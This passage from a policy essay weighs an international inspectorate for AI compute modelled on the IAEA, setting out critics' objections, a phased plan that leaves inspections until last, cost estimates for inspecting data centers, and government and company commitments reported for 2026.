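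They also argue that AI has no clear threshold to defend, because its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A state that accepts a limit on AI immediately gives up some economic and military benefit, and its rivals may soon find a way around the same limit. Together, these arguments make a strong case that no cartel could stop advanced AI from spreading worldwide.

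These arguments are less convincing against an agreement between the United States and China. Washington and Moscow could both build as many missiles as they could afford, and no cartel controlled the ingredients. The value of a missile force also rises gradually, since 1,100 missiles are only slightly more useful than 1,000. Washington and Moscow still agreed on missile numbers and inspected each other.

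Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they warn that work on an IAEA for AI takes time and energy away from more practical solutions. Existing regulators are better suited to handle faulty medical software or biased lending decisions. But they depend largely on companies applying for approval and on accidents becoming public, neither of which happens with a secret training run. Governments could use existing regulators for AI products and a separate inspectorate for the largest data centers.

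Other critics question the IAEA's record. Watson argues that the model has failed in *IAEA AI model has already failed*, while Belfield responds that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at setting standards and detecting violations. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, more usefully separates inspection from enforcement. In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked stronger measures at the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet the organization opened no official investigation. The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after a change of president.

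Wasil still considers inspectors valuable because governments need findings they can trust. He also argues that an AI agreement doesn't have to last forever and could give researchers time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to study how to control advanced systems. Horowitz and Kahn similarly say that export controls buy time and that the policy question is how to use it. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, even a ten-year agreement would require lowering the threshold repeatedly.

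Baker offers the most optimistic reply. He extends his argument about secrecy to costs and legal barriers, and finds that with enough preparation, all three problems could become no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. His argument covers only verification, so it doesn't show that governments would want the treaty. But Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

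### A plan that leaves inspections until last

Belfield would build the international AI agency in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes set up a network to share information and carry out joint tests.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn this work into common standards.
4. Officials compare companies' publications with their promises and try out remote monitoring of chips.
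5. Auditors make trial visits to data centers.

Even in the last phase, inspections would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might only examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features.

Nuclear inspection also grew slowly after the IAEA's founding in 1957. According to von Knebel, the IAEA's Board approved the first safeguards system in 1961, and inspectors first checked research reactors a year later. The rules initially covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output. The Board extended them to larger reactors by 1965 and to fuel fabrication, conversion and reprocessing plants over the next three years. These rules applied only to items that a state had agreed to submit. The first comprehensive agreement, with Finland, took effect in 1972.

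Baker points out that under the missile treaties, the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* says that states adopted the nonproliferation tools they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

But an AI agency founded in 2027 that followed the nuclear timetable would not begin comprehensive inspections until 2042. Ansari estimates that by then governments would probably have lost the chance to require monitoring features in nearly all advanced chips.

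Belfield also expects the agency to begin with only the United States and its allies, because Chinese anger over chip controls, Western fears of espionage and the general rivalry between the United States and China would keep China out. Such an agency could cover at most about 85% of GPU cluster performance, most of it American. It would let allies check American companies, but it would give the United States and China no assurance about each other.

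Trial visits could come much earlier, since inspectors can already count chips and check serial numbers. The United States and China could each open one commercial data center to a few of the other's experts for a week, without a treaty or a training limit. Baker recommends starting with a limited system, with legal powers that let governments expand it quickly when they have the political will. Even one exchange of visits would show which rules the companies' security teams could accept.

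### What inspection would cost

In 2023, Baker made a rough comparison between the burden of inspecting AI chips and that of IAEA safeguards.

- **Visits:** the IAEA made about 2,900 inspections in the field in 2019 and again in 2020, while the world had an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers, many without advanced AI chips.
- **Items examined:** AI inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year if there were 2.5 billion in the world, against the IAEA's 140,000 items.
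- **Lost production:** if inspections stop work at each nuclear facility for two days a year, they cost about 0.002% of world economic output, compared with 0.006% for AI chips.

The last figure for AI is deliberately too high, because it assumes that chips account for the entire world economy. Baker concluded that inspecting AI chips would cost either less than nuclear inspection or roughly the same, which he defined as less than ten times as much.

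The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. Von Knebel puts the safeguards share at 39% in 2020. At that share, safeguards now cost about €160 million a year, or €53,000 for each field verification, including the cameras, laboratories and analysts behind it.

The table applies that cost and the safeguards department's staff-per-visit ratio to the range of data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The assumed rate is either four visits a year to each data center above 10 megawatts or one a year to each above 0.1 megawatts.

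| Data centers covered | Visits a year | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 above 10 megawatts | 1,340 | 390 | €70 million |
| 1,325 above 10 megawatts | 5,300 | 1,540 | €280 million |
| 10,000 above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 | 2,900 | €530 million |
| 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts | 30,000 | 8,700 | €1.6 billion |
| IAEA safeguards, for comparison | About 3,000 | 870 | €160 million |

An inspectorate for large sites would therefore be between half and twice the size of the IAEA's safeguards department. The number of visits could be lower, because many of these data centers contain no AI chips. At the lower threshold, the inspectorate could be ten times as large, unless the agreement forced owners to move small clusters into shared buildings.

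Continuous monitoring would add to the cost. If the inspectorate stationed 30 people at each of the 50 largest sites, as the superpowers did at missile plants, it would need another 1,500 staff. It would also have to compete with technology companies for engineers. The table leaves out the cost of developing the secure instruments inspectors would need to reliably check what the chips compute.

Owners would also lose some computing time. In the earlier example, inspectors looking for a gap of 10,000 chips worldwide made 18,600 checks a year. On Baker's assumption about downtime, the checks would take up 1.86 million chip-days, or 0.025% of yearly capacity. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour, that time is worth about $90 million. If better algorithms meant that as few as 900 missing chips mattered, the loss would rise to about 0.28%, or $1 billion.

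Paying for inspection should be much easier than getting states and firms to agree to it, because these sums are small for the industry. There are 20.2 million AI chips in the world, so an annual budget of €280 million would be about €14 per chip, and one of €1.6 billion would be about €79. An H100 costs about $30,000.

Governments would still have to decide who pays. IAEA members contribute according to a scale based largely on national income. The United States provides about a quarter of the regular budget, so a late American payment can leave the agency short of cash. An AI inspectorate could instead collect a fee on each new chip. At €14 per chip per year over a five-year working life, the fee would be €70. This would protect the inspectorate from yearly budget disputes, but its income would depend on the growth of the industry it inspected.

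### What governments and companies have agreed to so far

In September 2026, governments and AI companies made several new commitments. None of them, as reported, includes declared data centers or international inspections.

After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with communication, setting up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

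On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could in principle check a list of chips, but the reported terms don't require one, and China would have little reason to trust an audit it took no part in.

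The companies' promise to host embedded evaluators comes closer to inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The evaluators would be on the premises regularly, unlike most nuclear inspectors, but only at the companies' invitation. If Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the evaluators a register of the chips the companies use and let them check a random sample, governments could see how a declaration works in practice before negotiating a treaty.
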